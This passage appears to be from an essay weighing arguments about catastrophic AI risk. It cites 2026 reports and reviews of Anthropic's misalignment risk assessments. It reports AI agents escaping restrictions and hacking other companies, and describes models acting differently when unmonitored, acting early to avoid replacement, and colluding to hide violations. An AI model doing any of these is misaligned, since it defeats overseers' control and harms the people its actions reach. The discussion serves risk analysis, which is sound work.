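Some AI systems have misbehaved before they could do catastrophic harm, which is what people who expect several chances would hope for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their restrictions in May 2026, reached the internet and hacked other companies in July. Harms's argument that weak systems have little reason to try does not seem to rule out incidents like this. An agent may have a narrow aim, such as cheating on a task, that does not require defeating humanity. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon may also have reason to act early, even with poor odds.

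OpenAI and Anthropic also responded to the incidents. Both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. But warnings take time to reach people who could act on them. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July, and the public learned only in August that the situation had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

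Anthropic's risk reports show how far a company can judge new models by its experience with earlier ones. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, arguing in part that experience with earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. It acknowledged that its case was limited because relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

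METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was that the July models posed a low risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

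The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. Their verdict is still informative, since a system that is safe because it is weak gives little evidence about how a stronger one would behave.

The argument that AI is safe because it is weak also stops holding as models improve, and it may be hard to tell when that happens. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR had much more access to private data for a separate November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The group agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already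 crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

Tests of behaviour may become less informative too. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher at OpenAI argues that models increasingly recognise when people are watching or controlling them. Future experiments would then reveal almost nothing new about how models would act when free, and models would seem more and more aligned whether or not they were. "Almost nothing" may be too strong, since researchers can also examine a model's internal workings or investigate incidents like those of 2026. But if the trend continues, people could learn less about AI's real aims from each new generation, even if its abilities grow smoothly.

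Good behaviour in current AI models has not convinced everyone who works closely with them that future models will stay under control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

### What would change each side's mind

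Defenders of the book need more than the claim that AI will pass the human level. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) rely on much the same premises as the case Grace examined: that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be lethally wrong. To be nearly certain of disaster even if progress is gradual, they must also assume that lessons from weaker systems will fail when they matter most, and that the world's defences will not keep up.

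Good evidence against them would come from tests in which one team secretly trains a model to have a harmful goal and another team has to find that goal. If the searchers kept succeeding over several generations of increasingly capable models, including models that knew about the tests, it would be harder to believe that the lessons must fail. The book's case would also be weaker if attackers with the best AI found it steadily harder to break into well-defended systems.

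People who expect several chances to bring AI under control assume that dangerous tendencies will appear early, and that companies and governments will act on what they see. A model that passed every test and then behaved very differently in settings with no sign of monitoring would be strong evidence against the first assumption. Repeated incidents that companies took months to notice, or answered only by patching the specific fault, would undermine the second.

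The argument that AI will be restrained in the same way as firms assumes that people will keep jobs that AI systems depend on, and that rival systems will report one another's misconduct. The first assumption would look doubtful if a large company ran for a year with nobody on its staff able to stop it, and the second if AI systems from competing developers helped one another hide violations. The comparison with firms would be much stronger if the systems reliably exposed one another even when cooperating would have benefited them more.
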